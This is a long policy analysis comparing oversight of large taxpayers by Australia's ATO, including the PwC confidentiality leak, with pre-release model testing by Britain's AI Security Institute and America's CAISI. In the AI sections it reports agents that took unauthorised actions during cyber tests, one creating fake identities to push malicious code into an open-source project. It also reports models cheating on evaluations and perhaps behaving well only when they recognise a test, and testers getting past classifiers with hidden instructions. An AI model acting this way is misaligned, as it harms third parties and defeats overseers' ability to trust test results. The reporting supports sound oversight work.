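If the company passes, the ATO considers seven further factors. One is the quality of the company's controls, which must reach at least the second of three stages. The second stage requires the controls to be well designed, but only the third requires evidence that they work in practice. The ATO can therefore give a company its top rating without evidence that the company's controls work.

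The ATO reviews companies with a low rating every year. Those with a high rating get a lighter approach for three years, and in the fourth the ATO collects fresh evidence, according to its *Top 100 justified trust program*. The Dutch scheme could have benefited from such a rule, since its longest-standing participants had the weakest controls.

In 2025 the ATO escalated 6% of its reviews of the 1,000 or so other companies to further action, compared with 11% since that programme began. The lower rate could mean that the companies have improved or that the reviewers have become easier to satisfy.

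The ATO estimates that large companies paid 94.1% of the tax they owed for 2022–23 when they filed, and 96.3% after it intervened. It reports an improvement since 2016, but the government also began funding a special taskforce on tax avoidance that year, so justified trust may not be the cause. Like HMRC's estimate, this one depends on the agency's own view of what the law requires.

### What the judges read

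The review of settlements began after a Senate inquiry into corporate tax avoidance aired public concern about them. In July 2015 the ATO asked Garry Downes, a former Federal Court judge, to help design and test a review. He examined 16 settlements and advised on how much assurance a judge who was not a tax expert could give, and on whether to review settlements before or after the parties signed them.

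In February 2017 the ATO made the review permanent. It appointed three retired judges, including Downes, each to examine different settlements after they were signed, and later increased the number to five. Australian Tenders' *Independent Assurance of Settlements Panel* (2025) advertised places for up to six "retired eminent experts".

A large company's settlement goes to a judge automatically if it meets any of three conditions:

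- the ATO was claiming more than A$50 million before the settlement;
- the company agreed to pay more than A$20 million;
- the ATO gave up more than A$20 million.

Senior officials can add other cases, such as settlements that are the first of their kind or likely to interest the public. They can also refer a case in which a former senior ATO official represented the company, a sensible precaution against the revolving door.

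The judge has to decide whether the settlement was a "fair and reasonable" outcome for the Australian community. Sir Andrew Park used a stricter test in his single review, which was whether HMRC had done at least as well as it could expect in court.

The judges have found nearly every settlement fair in the reviews whose outcomes are public. They approved all of the first nine settlements and all 15 that they reviewed in 2021–22. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2023) reported that they also approved every settlement they reviewed in 2022–23. The ATO's *Findings report* (2026) gives the same result for the five settlements with public and multinational businesses that judges reviewed in 2025–26. The ATO's *Independent assurance of settlements program* counts 84 reviews so far but does not give the number of settlements that the judges faulted.

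This record is reassuring about large giveaways. Officials know that a former judge will probably read the file of any very large settlement, which may discourage bad deals. But the ATO chooses the judges and receives their reports, and the public learns little beyond the verdicts.

The test could also miss a consistent bias. Suppose any settlement between A$50 million and A$80 million would be reasonable in a dispute, and the ATO accepts A$52 million. A judge should approve it. But if the ATO settled every dispute near the bottom of its reasonable range, the judges would approve every settlement and the public would still lose a lot of money. Judges who read separate cases are not well placed to notice such a pattern.

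The retired judges don't review cases in which the ATO concedes completely. The ATO counts an agreement as a settlement only if at least one side gives up part of what it believes the law requires. If officials decide during an audit that the company was right, there is no settlement to review. Most such decisions are probably honest, but an official who wanted to favour a company could do it this way.

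Delay is a smaller problem. Twelve settlements were waiting for review in June 2026, which would take more than two years to clear at that year's pace. The ATO originally wanted prompt reviews so that its officials would still remember the facts.

### What the ATO publishes about settlements

The ATO reported 30 settlements with public and multinational businesses in 2025–26, worth A$1.31 billion in tax. It also publishes the "settlement variance", the share of its original claim that it gave up:

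variance = (original claim − settlement) / original claim.

The variance for these businesses was 42% in 2025–26 and averaged 41% over five years, about the same as for all taxpayers. On this measure, large companies do not seem to get softer treatment than small ones.

However, the measure depends heavily on the original claim. If the ATO claims A$100 million and settles for A$58 million, the variance is 42%. If it had claimed A$70 million and settled for the same amount, the variance would be 17%. A variance could therefore be low because the agency was timid in its claims, or high because it exaggerated them. Someone has to read the case file to judge whether A$58 million was enough.

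The ATO is willing to confront large companies. In 2025–26 it imposed penalties of more than A$10 million on each of five companies, A$406 million in all. It also lost four of the seven court and tribunal decisions in its disputes with public and multinational businesses, though two of the losses were under appeal. Seven decisions are very few, but HMRC wins far more often, and the losses suggest that the ATO doesn't litigate only its safest cases.

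The details of each settlement stay secret. In a press release about one of them, the ATO (2024) said that tax secrecy covered the terms and cited the former judges' reviews as assurance that such settlements were fair. The ATO encourages companies to announce their settlements, and sometimes requires an announcement as part of the settlement.

The ATO also publishes a yearly report on corporate tax that names large companies and gives their total income, taxable income and tax payable. Readers can find companies with high revenue and little tax, but they can't tell whether past losses, lawful deductions or a generous settlement explains the gap. It is also hard to tell whether publication has changed companies' behaviour. The first figures appeared in December 2015, months before justified trust and the taskforce began, so a later improvement in compliance could be due to any of the three.

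### The national auditor's findings

The Australian National Audit Office examined the system in 2017 and concluded in *The Australian Taxation Office's Use of Settlements* that the ATO used settlements effectively. The auditors tested 60 settlements, including those with the largest concessions in each ATO division, and found that an official with the right authority had approved every one. The division for large companies followed the rules best and was the only one that required a second senior official to sign.

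The records were worse. In a quarter of the cases, the file lacked enough evidence to support some of the amounts. Officials had to record the outcome within 14 days of signing, but did so in only 62% of cases, and one record was more than a year late. In the pilot, Downes had already recommended better records of why the ATO settled, and the ATO had redesigned its form so that officials would document negotiations as they happened. HMRC's missing note of its meeting with Goldman Sachs shows why such records are useful.

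The auditors mostly checked procedure. They relied on the judges' first nine approvals as evidence that large companies had paid enough, so the audit adds little independent support for that conclusion.

ANAO also suggested that the judges review some smaller settlements and some chosen at random, as Downes had proposed. Unfortunately, the criteria the ATO published in 2026 still don't include random selection, so officials can predict fairly well which settlements a judge will never see.

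The ATO disclosed more to the public than its counterparts did. In 2015–16 it published the number and value of its settlements and broke them down by type of taxpayer. The American agency published only the number and value, and the British and New Zealand agencies published none of this information.

### The PwC leak

PwC is one of the world's four largest accounting firms, and its Australian partners advised both multinational companies and the government. In December 2013 one of those partners, Peter Collins, signed a confidentiality agreement with the Australian Treasury. He then joined a group advising on new rules against profit shifting, the practice of moving profits to low-tax countries. Governments consult people like Collins for their knowledge of how companies are likely to get around a new rule.

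The government announced one of these rules, the Multinational Anti-Avoidance Law, in May 2015, and it took effect on 1 January 2016. Collins had shared confidential information from the consultations with colleagues in Australia and abroad. They used it to market ways around the law to existing and potential clients, in a plan called Project North America. *PwC* (2023), a report by the Australian Senate's Finance and Public Administration References Committee, puts the firm's fees from the first stage at A$2.5 million or more, and the tax at risk at A$180 million a year.

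In April 2015, Collins and PwC's head of tax, Tom Seymour, appeared before the Senate's inquiry into corporate tax avoidance. Seymour said he had "the utmost faith in the ethical standards of the people we employ", though the breaches were already under way.

### Why it took seven years to come out

The ATO noticed by April 2016 that companies were restructuring to avoid the new law, and later that year it formally demanded information from the four big accounting firms. PwC withheld thousands of documents by claiming legal professional privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. In a separate dispute in 2022, the Federal Court rejected more than half of the PwC privilege claims it ruled on.

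Towards the end of 2017, the ATO found signs of the leak in emails that privilege did not cover. Tax secrecy law, which protects taxpayers' information, prevented it from telling Treasury what it had found. Instead, it expressed general concern and asked for a copy of the confidentiality agreement signed by Collins, who was leaking the government's information. In February 2018, Treasury had Collins sign a third confidentiality agreement.

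The ATO gave selected documents to the federal police in March 2018, but about a year later the two agencies concluded that the evidence did not justify a formal investigation. In July 2020 the ATO referred the matter to the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax advisers. The board announced its decision in January 2023, and the Australian Financial Review revealed the story that month, as ICIJ's *Accounting giant PwC is in crisis mode* recounts.

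The board's first sanctions were modest. Tax Practitioners Board (2023) announced that it had cancelled Collins's registration and banned him from registering again for two years. It ordered PwC to train its staff, keep a register of confidentiality agreements and report every six months. In March, Seymour, by then the firm's chief executive, still called the affair a "perception issue".

That changed on 2 May 2023, when a Senate committee published 144 pages of PwC's internal emails, which the board had supplied in answer to a senator's question. The names were blacked out, but the emails showed that several partners had known what was going on. Seymour stepped down within a week. Treasury called in the police, and PwC apologised and put nine partners on leave. It later gave the Senate the names of 63 people who had received at least one of the emails, though it said many might not have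 known the information was confidential.

### Sanctions and reforms

PwC had 188 federal contracts worth about A$507 million when the scandal broke, according to the Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025). In November 2023, PwC sold its government consulting business and agreed not to compete for most such work for five years. It also agreed not to bid for new federal contracts from April 2024, a pause that lasted until July 2025. The department stressed that the pause was an agreement and not a punishment.

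The department then decided that agencies should treat PwC like any other supplier, though it will monitor the firm until June 2027. The Department of Finance's *PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) Australia* (2026), a briefing for ministers, records that in September 2025 the board banned Seymour from registering as a tax agent for four years. Three other partners received private letters of caution, and two of them still worked at the firm. The police investigation was still open.

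It is hard for a government to punish a firm that so many of its agencies depend on. PwC also carried out internal audits for the police until they ended its contracts in July 2023 (The Canberra Times, *AFP has terminated all PwC contracts as investigation continues*, 2024). In January 2026, the largest of the firm's three remaining federal contracts was with ANAO, which paid it to help audit a state-owned broadband company.

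Most of the reforms the department describes concern suppliers. Contracts now require firms to report serious misconduct, and a code of conduct has applied since July 2024. The government also strengthened the regulators' powers and ordered a review of whether its confidentiality agreements were legally binding and enforceable. In September 2025, a senator introduced a bill to exclude unethical contractors from government work, but the department raised problems with it. When legislators questioned KPMG, another of the big four, over a separate scandal, The Business Times' *KPMG Australia spars with lawmakers amid probe into scandal* (2026) noted that people were still asking why there were no tighter laws.

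### A failure of consultation

A review of settlements could not have caught Collins, even if the judges had assessed every settlement correctly. The judges read the files of disputes that the ATO has settled with companies. Collins took his information from Treasury before the law existed, when no company could yet have a dispute about it.

The case also differs from regulatory capture. There is no sign that Collins persuaded Treasury to weaken the law, and the ATO pursued the companies that tried to avoid it. The firm did harm by selling what it had learned from officials rather than by withholding information from them, so this was not informational capture either.

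Treasury relied on a promise that Collins signed three times. PwC was supposed to manage the conflict between advising the government and advising the companies the law targeted, but the board found PwC's arrangements inadequate. Treasury could have consulted only people whose firms did not sell tax advice, but they would have known less about how companies avoid tax. It could also have released its drafts to everyone at once, which would have removed PwC's advantage over its rivals but given every company the same early warning.

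The ATO found the leak because it could legally demand documents from a firm that did not want to hand them over. Even with that power, it took more than a year to find the first signs, and the public did not hear about them for another five years.

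## Britain's AI Security Institute

Unlike the Australian Taxation Office, Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand anything from the companies it examines. Developers have still fixed serious flaws it found. But in September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the institute's main partners, released a powerful model without showing it to the institute first. The White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to let American agencies test new models before the British institute did.

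### Access by agreement

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and it took its present name on 14 February 2025. According to CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, the institute has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which have shared frontier models with it before release. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a September 2025 post about its "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December. Its partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, covers tests of safeguards and dangerous capabilities, and research on how society can withstand harm from AI.

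The list describes each partnership in a sentence or two. The terms that matter most for capture are more specific, such as whether a developer may comment on a draft report, delay it or remove parts of it, and whether researchers may test a former employer's models. The institute's founding paper left decisions about publication, including who sees what, to the institute.

The relationship also goes beyond testing. The AI Security Institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches and supports their decisions about safety. It probably learns things this way that no test would reveal, but it also becomes both an adviser to the companies and a tester of their models. If its researchers helped a company design a safeguard, they may be reluctant to report that the safeguard failed. The Stevens committee had a similar worry about Dutch tax officials.

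### Staff from the companies, inside a government that wants growth

Before its move to a new department in July 2026, the institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Some of its leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, its first chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CEPA thinks hiring from the leading companies helped the institute win their trust.

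The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) argued that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they are independent and have no conflicts of interest. It is harder to say this of staff who recently worked for a developer, unless the institute keeps them away from their former employer's models. Makkai and Braithwaite's study of nursing-home inspectors suggests that the institute should also consider where its staff hope to work next. Irving, at least, does not seem to be seeking the industry's favour. After leaving the institute, he said that the leading companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

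The institute's place in government creates a different conflict, because one department, the Cabinet Office, is now responsible for testing AI models, for adopting them and for the economic benefits the government hopes to get from them. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced a new AI Taskforce at the same time, to run the government's AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" for growth. The Cabinet Office also took charge of getting the civil service to use more AI.

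Leung was the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's technology chief at the same time. When she left both jobs, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists her new roles as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce.

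There is no evidence that Leung or anyone else softened a finding to protect an investment. But a critical test report on a company about to announce a large British data centre could embarrass ministers, much as reopening the Goldman Sachs settlement threatened to.

### How much a test can establish before release

The institute described its methods in *Early lessons*. It planned three tiers of testing, in which a worrying or surprising result at one tier triggers the next.

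| Tier | Main methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Manual attempts to bring out a model's abilities, new ways of attacking its safeguards, some testing by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with experiments on human volunteers | Several weeks |

Running the first two tiers one after the other would take the institute two to four weeks, and the third would add several more. The institute called the tight timelines before a release a key challenge.

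Some of the automated tests are sets of questions, and a second AI model marks the answers using a guide written by experts. Others are longer tasks. In one common type, the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden "flag". Experts also try to get dangerous help from the model. The experiments with volunteers compare people who use the model with people who use existing tools, such as internet search, to see how much difference the model makes.

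A short test is more likely to underestimate a model than a long one. A model may fail a task only because the testers have not found the right instructions, tools or extra training to bring out its full ability. The institute said that the light tier gives low confidence that testers have seen the most a model can do. In 2026 it also found that an AI agent's measured capability changes when the agent is allowed more computing power. A developer that allows only a few days of access may therefore get a milder report than it deserves, even if the institute's staff do their best.

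The institute continues to test some models after release, much as the Internal Revenue Service can return to an unresolved issue after a company files its tax return. The institute can then warn the public and the developer about problems it finds, but people are already using the model. If a week of testing found no problems, that would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

### What the testing achieved

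By February 2024, the institute had begun testing models before their release. By October 2024, it had published results for four language models and carried out several pre-deployment tests. CEPA now says the institute has tested more than 30 frontier models, but doesn't say how many it tested before release. In December 2025, the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of these evaluations.

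Changes made by developers are a better measure of the institute's value than the number of models it has tested, which shows how busy it has been. The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-5. Before the model's release in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing it. This account comes from CEPA, whose author held a Google Public Policy Fellowship. Google owns one of the companies the institute tests, but she had no obvious reason to flatter the institute about OpenAI. OpenAI might have found some of the vulnerabilities without help, but it had evidently not fixed them when it handed the model over.

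According to CEPA, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Fixing the known gaps does not keep a model secure for long. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated method for bypassing the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. It has also tested safeguards jointly with its American counterpart, and by July 2026 it was trying to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally on their own models.

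The best-known evaluation came in April 2026. Anthropic had decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release, and the institute was the only non-American body allowed to judge its safety. It published its results within a week. Mythos Preview continued earlier models' improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and did significantly better in multi-step simulated cyber-attacks. CEPA describes this as a warning that the model could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. The institute's own summary is more cautious because it concerns simulations. Soon afterwards, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks.

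Results like these are useful to a government even when no developer changes anything. The institute found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without help was doubling every few months. It also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers need such figures to decide how quickly to strengthen the country's cyber defences, and would have little reason to trust figures that came only from the companies.

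### An accident during testing

In July 2026 the institute caused an incident of its own while testing how well AI agents could carry out cyber-attacks. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure their full ability. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took unauthorised actions, some of which affected real people and systems. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

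In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

The institute disclosed the incident, although it embarrassed the institute and two of its partners. In October it described the security changes it had made and admitted that more work remained. It also published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

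Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its good result is weak evidence of how it will behave once customers are using it. The public disagreement is also a healthy sign, because a captured institute would probably have accepted Anthropic's explanation.

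### The models the institute did not receive

The first warning about access came in June 2026, when the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). American officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. The institute had Mythos 5 by late July, since it used the model in the tests that went wrong.

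On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for approved cybersecurity and life-science organisations, without submitting it to the institute. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) says this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access. The institute tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra the same week.

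Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made generally available with stronger safeguards. The institute could presumably have tested Fable 5.1 like any other customer. But Fable's safeguards block many requests about biology and cybersecurity, where the institute most needs to know what the underlying model can do. Anthropic did have METR, a research organisation in California, test the model, and the results agreed with the company's view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research. METR also works by invitation, and unlike the institute, it cannot use a state's secret intelligence.

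On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the official reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. An American official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

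Two days before the report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the Claude release as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. OpenAI declined to say whether it had complied.

It is unclear how far the White House was responsible for the first refusal. Butcher writes that the White House ordered companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Other reports call it a request and say only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. Anthropic's launch statement, which mentioned the US government, fits Butcher's version, but the company might also have had commercial reasons to limit access.

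The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that neither the administration nor the two companies immediately responded to questions about the report. The dispute had lasted about six weeks, during which Anthropic and OpenAI released at least three new models besides Mythos 5.1 and Astra.

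None of the tax programmes faced a problem like this. A company might hide a transaction from HMRC, but not because a foreign government had asked it to. The institute depends on the goodwill of both the developers and the American government, because most of the developers are based in the United States. Ministers restored its access through diplomacy, but this American administration or a later one could take it away again.

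### The argument about compulsory testing

Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In August he still defended the voluntary system, although he did not rule out legislation. His defence was reasonable at the time, because a legal right to see models adds little if companies already provide them, but Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a few weeks later.

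A better argument for voluntary testing is that a law can require a developer to hand over a model but could not easily require the informal explanations that help testers understand it. A developer under legal compulsion might provide only what the law listed. The tax cases suggest that this fear is exaggerated, since companies disclose problems to HMRC and the ATO even though both agencies have strong legal powers.

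The law would also be difficult to write because, as eWEEK points out, it would have to specify whether testing covers only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. The distinction matters because the agents in the institute's July tests could contact real people only through the internet access that the testers had given them.

On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, asked for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". The committee was concerned with much more than frontier models, including discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. Sobel was hardly neutral, since he also sponsors a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain,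 but the committee's members come from both Houses and several parties.

The government's tone had changed by October, when Narayan was preparing a speech warning that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves and the government planned to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that one new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes it, Britain would have a reserve power over model testing for the first time. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid implies that ministers would also need a milder response to a company's refusal than banning a popular product.

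The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on 13 October on subjects including their work with the institute. It heard from the institute the same day. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's approach. The second is the lack of statutory powers for access to models. Others include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, the lack of a power to stop a dangerous model, and weak protection for whistleblowers.

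Burnham responded to some of this on 30 November, when he told another committee that countries must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says his government wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree common standards before introducing a dedicated AI law at home.

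The September dispute gives some support to Burnham's order of priorities. If Washington tells an American company not to share a model and London tells it to share, a British law may only delay the model's release in Britain. The institute would learn nothing from the delay, and people elsewhere would still use the model. But the G20 includes governments that disagree deeply about AI, and President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Britain has also been slow to join existing international efforts. Wingate (2026) reports in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that by late September Britain had still not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory steps before release.

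A law would be most useful in the opposite case, where a developer refuses access for its own reasons and no foreign government is involved, because the institute can currently only ask again.

### How the institute does on the four tests

The published record counts against the idea that the institute routinely softens its findings. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But the institute could publish many harsh results and still withhold the worst. To settle the question, someone like Sir Andrew Park would have to compare its confidential reports with its public ones.

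The institute's partners get early warning of their models' weaknesses, which other developers may not. OpenAI learned about GPT-5's weaknesses in time to fix them before release. The institute and its American counterpart evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 and published results showing that it trailed the leading American models. Early warning is fair in exchange for early access, and there is no sign that partners face easier tests. The institute has released its testing software, Inspect, so other researchers can at least run similar tests on different companies' models.

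The timing of the report on GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that the institute will act against a partner. The report came four days after the news of the White House's request, when the institute had good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The dispute with Anthropic over Mythos 5 became public less than two weeks after the reported reversal. The Cabinet Office was much gentler when asked about the missing Mythos 5.1, saying only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with its partners, including Anthropic. That may have been sensible diplomacy, but if the department never complains in public when a company withholds a model, other companies can more easily do the same.

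Outside checks are the institute's weakest point. Parliament can question its directors, and the institute has published some of its communications with ministers, including de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The National Audit Office could presumably read the institute's files but would need technical experts to judge the tests.

The institute also can't check everything the companies tell it. Developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, long before anyone outside receives a copy to test. The institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, sets out what evidence would help governments and the public track this. The companies hold most of that evidence, and under the present agreements they decide how much of it to share.

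## The US testing agreements with AI developers, 2024 to May 2026

Most companies that build frontier models are American, so the US government has more ways to pressure them than Britain does. But US testing began with voluntary agreements. The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards.

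Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes as not legally binding. The company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the two sides would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

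### A new name and a second job

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gained new duties to compare American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries, represent American interests abroad, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

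MacKenzie published a statement in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission", while Carvao (2025) saw the change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Both had a point. The testing continued, but the agency that tested the companies now also had to argue against foreign regulation of their products, and a bad test result would make that argument harder. The government created this conflict of interest openly, as a matter of policy, and it would exist even if every tester were scrupulous.

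NIST has since changed the name again, but its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same duties, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### What the companies hand over

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI had updated their earlier agreements. The updates brought them into line with Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy of July 2025.

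The new agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may be unable to help or may only be following its safety training, and testers can tell which if they have a version that doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. CAISI gives developers feedback, and they decide whether to use it to improve their products.

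NIST's announcements only summarise the agreements, and they leave out the terms that would matter most to someone worried about capture:

- how long before release a developer must provide a model, and which models count as major;
- whether the developer can comment on a report, change it or stop CAISI from publishing it;
- what happens if a developer withholds a model;
- whether CAISI's staff can test a former employer's models, or go to work for a company they have tested.

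They also don't explain what changed in the renegotiation, beyond its general purpose, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI gave anything up to keep its access.

*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that by 11 May the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website without immediately explaining why. The administration was then debating an executive order on AI security. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) reported a sharp split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role in evaluating models. That dispute might explain the removal, but nobody has shown that it does.

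Axios notes that the agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearing new models before release. The companies must have been negotiating for longer than a day, but they could probably see that stricter rules were possible, which may have given them a reason to sign. Araujo and colleagues similarly suspect that companies cooperate partly to avoid something worse.

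### What the institutes published in 2024

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, which shows that developers did provide access. The total is little evidence of the tests' quality, and NIST doesn't say whether it counts several tests of one model separately.

The first public results came in late 2024, when the American and British institutes published joint reports on two models that are now out of date. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The model solved 13 of the 40 public cybersecurity challenges the American testers gave it, one fewer than the best comparable model. In biology it usually scored well below human experts, but it sometimes outperformed them when the testers gave it specialist software.

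Publicly known methods got past the safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British testers could routinely get past them too. The summary immediately adds that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, which was true but softened the finding. Even so, the institutes had published a plainly critical result about a partner.

The second report, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, found that o1 could solve 18 of 40 cybersecurity challenges, including three in cryptography that no comparable model had solved. The testers received a version that had trouble using software tools, so they adapted their methods and warned that a better-tuned version might do better. They published no results on o1's safeguards and did not explain why.

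Both companies learned the findings before they released the models, so they could act on them in time. The public did not see the findings until 28 days after the release of Claude and 13 days after the release of o1, so it could not use them to argue for a delay.

### The flaws found in 2025

In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems available to the agent and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

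CAISI had received early access to the product, but seems to have found the flaws in the version OpenAI had already released. Its team at first thought attackers could not exploit them, and found otherwise only after more work. A test that ended on the day of release would probably have missed the danger.

Anthropic asked the American and British testers to attack several versions of its classifiers, filters for catching attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The testers found that hidden instructions and disguised requests could get through. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some of these weaknesses. In one case it redesigned the system, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. Anthropic doesn't say how long these changes took.

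OpenAI says it assessed all the British institute's reports on its biological safeguards and that they led to various fixes. It doesn't claim to have finished before it released GPT-5, whereas CEPA says the company fixed every flaw before the release. The collaboration began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

The testers had advantages that a criminal would lack. Both companies gave them unprotected models, unreleased safeguards and internal documents, and OpenAI stopped its system from banning the British testers' accounts. Some of the flaws would therefore have been hard for anyone else to find. But OpenAI had organised more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, so the institute probably found flaws the company would otherwise have missed.

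Almost all the public detail about the testing comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both published accounts on 12 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) directed readers to those accounts and gave no findings of its own. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did much the same, though it confirmed that the companies had provided deep access.

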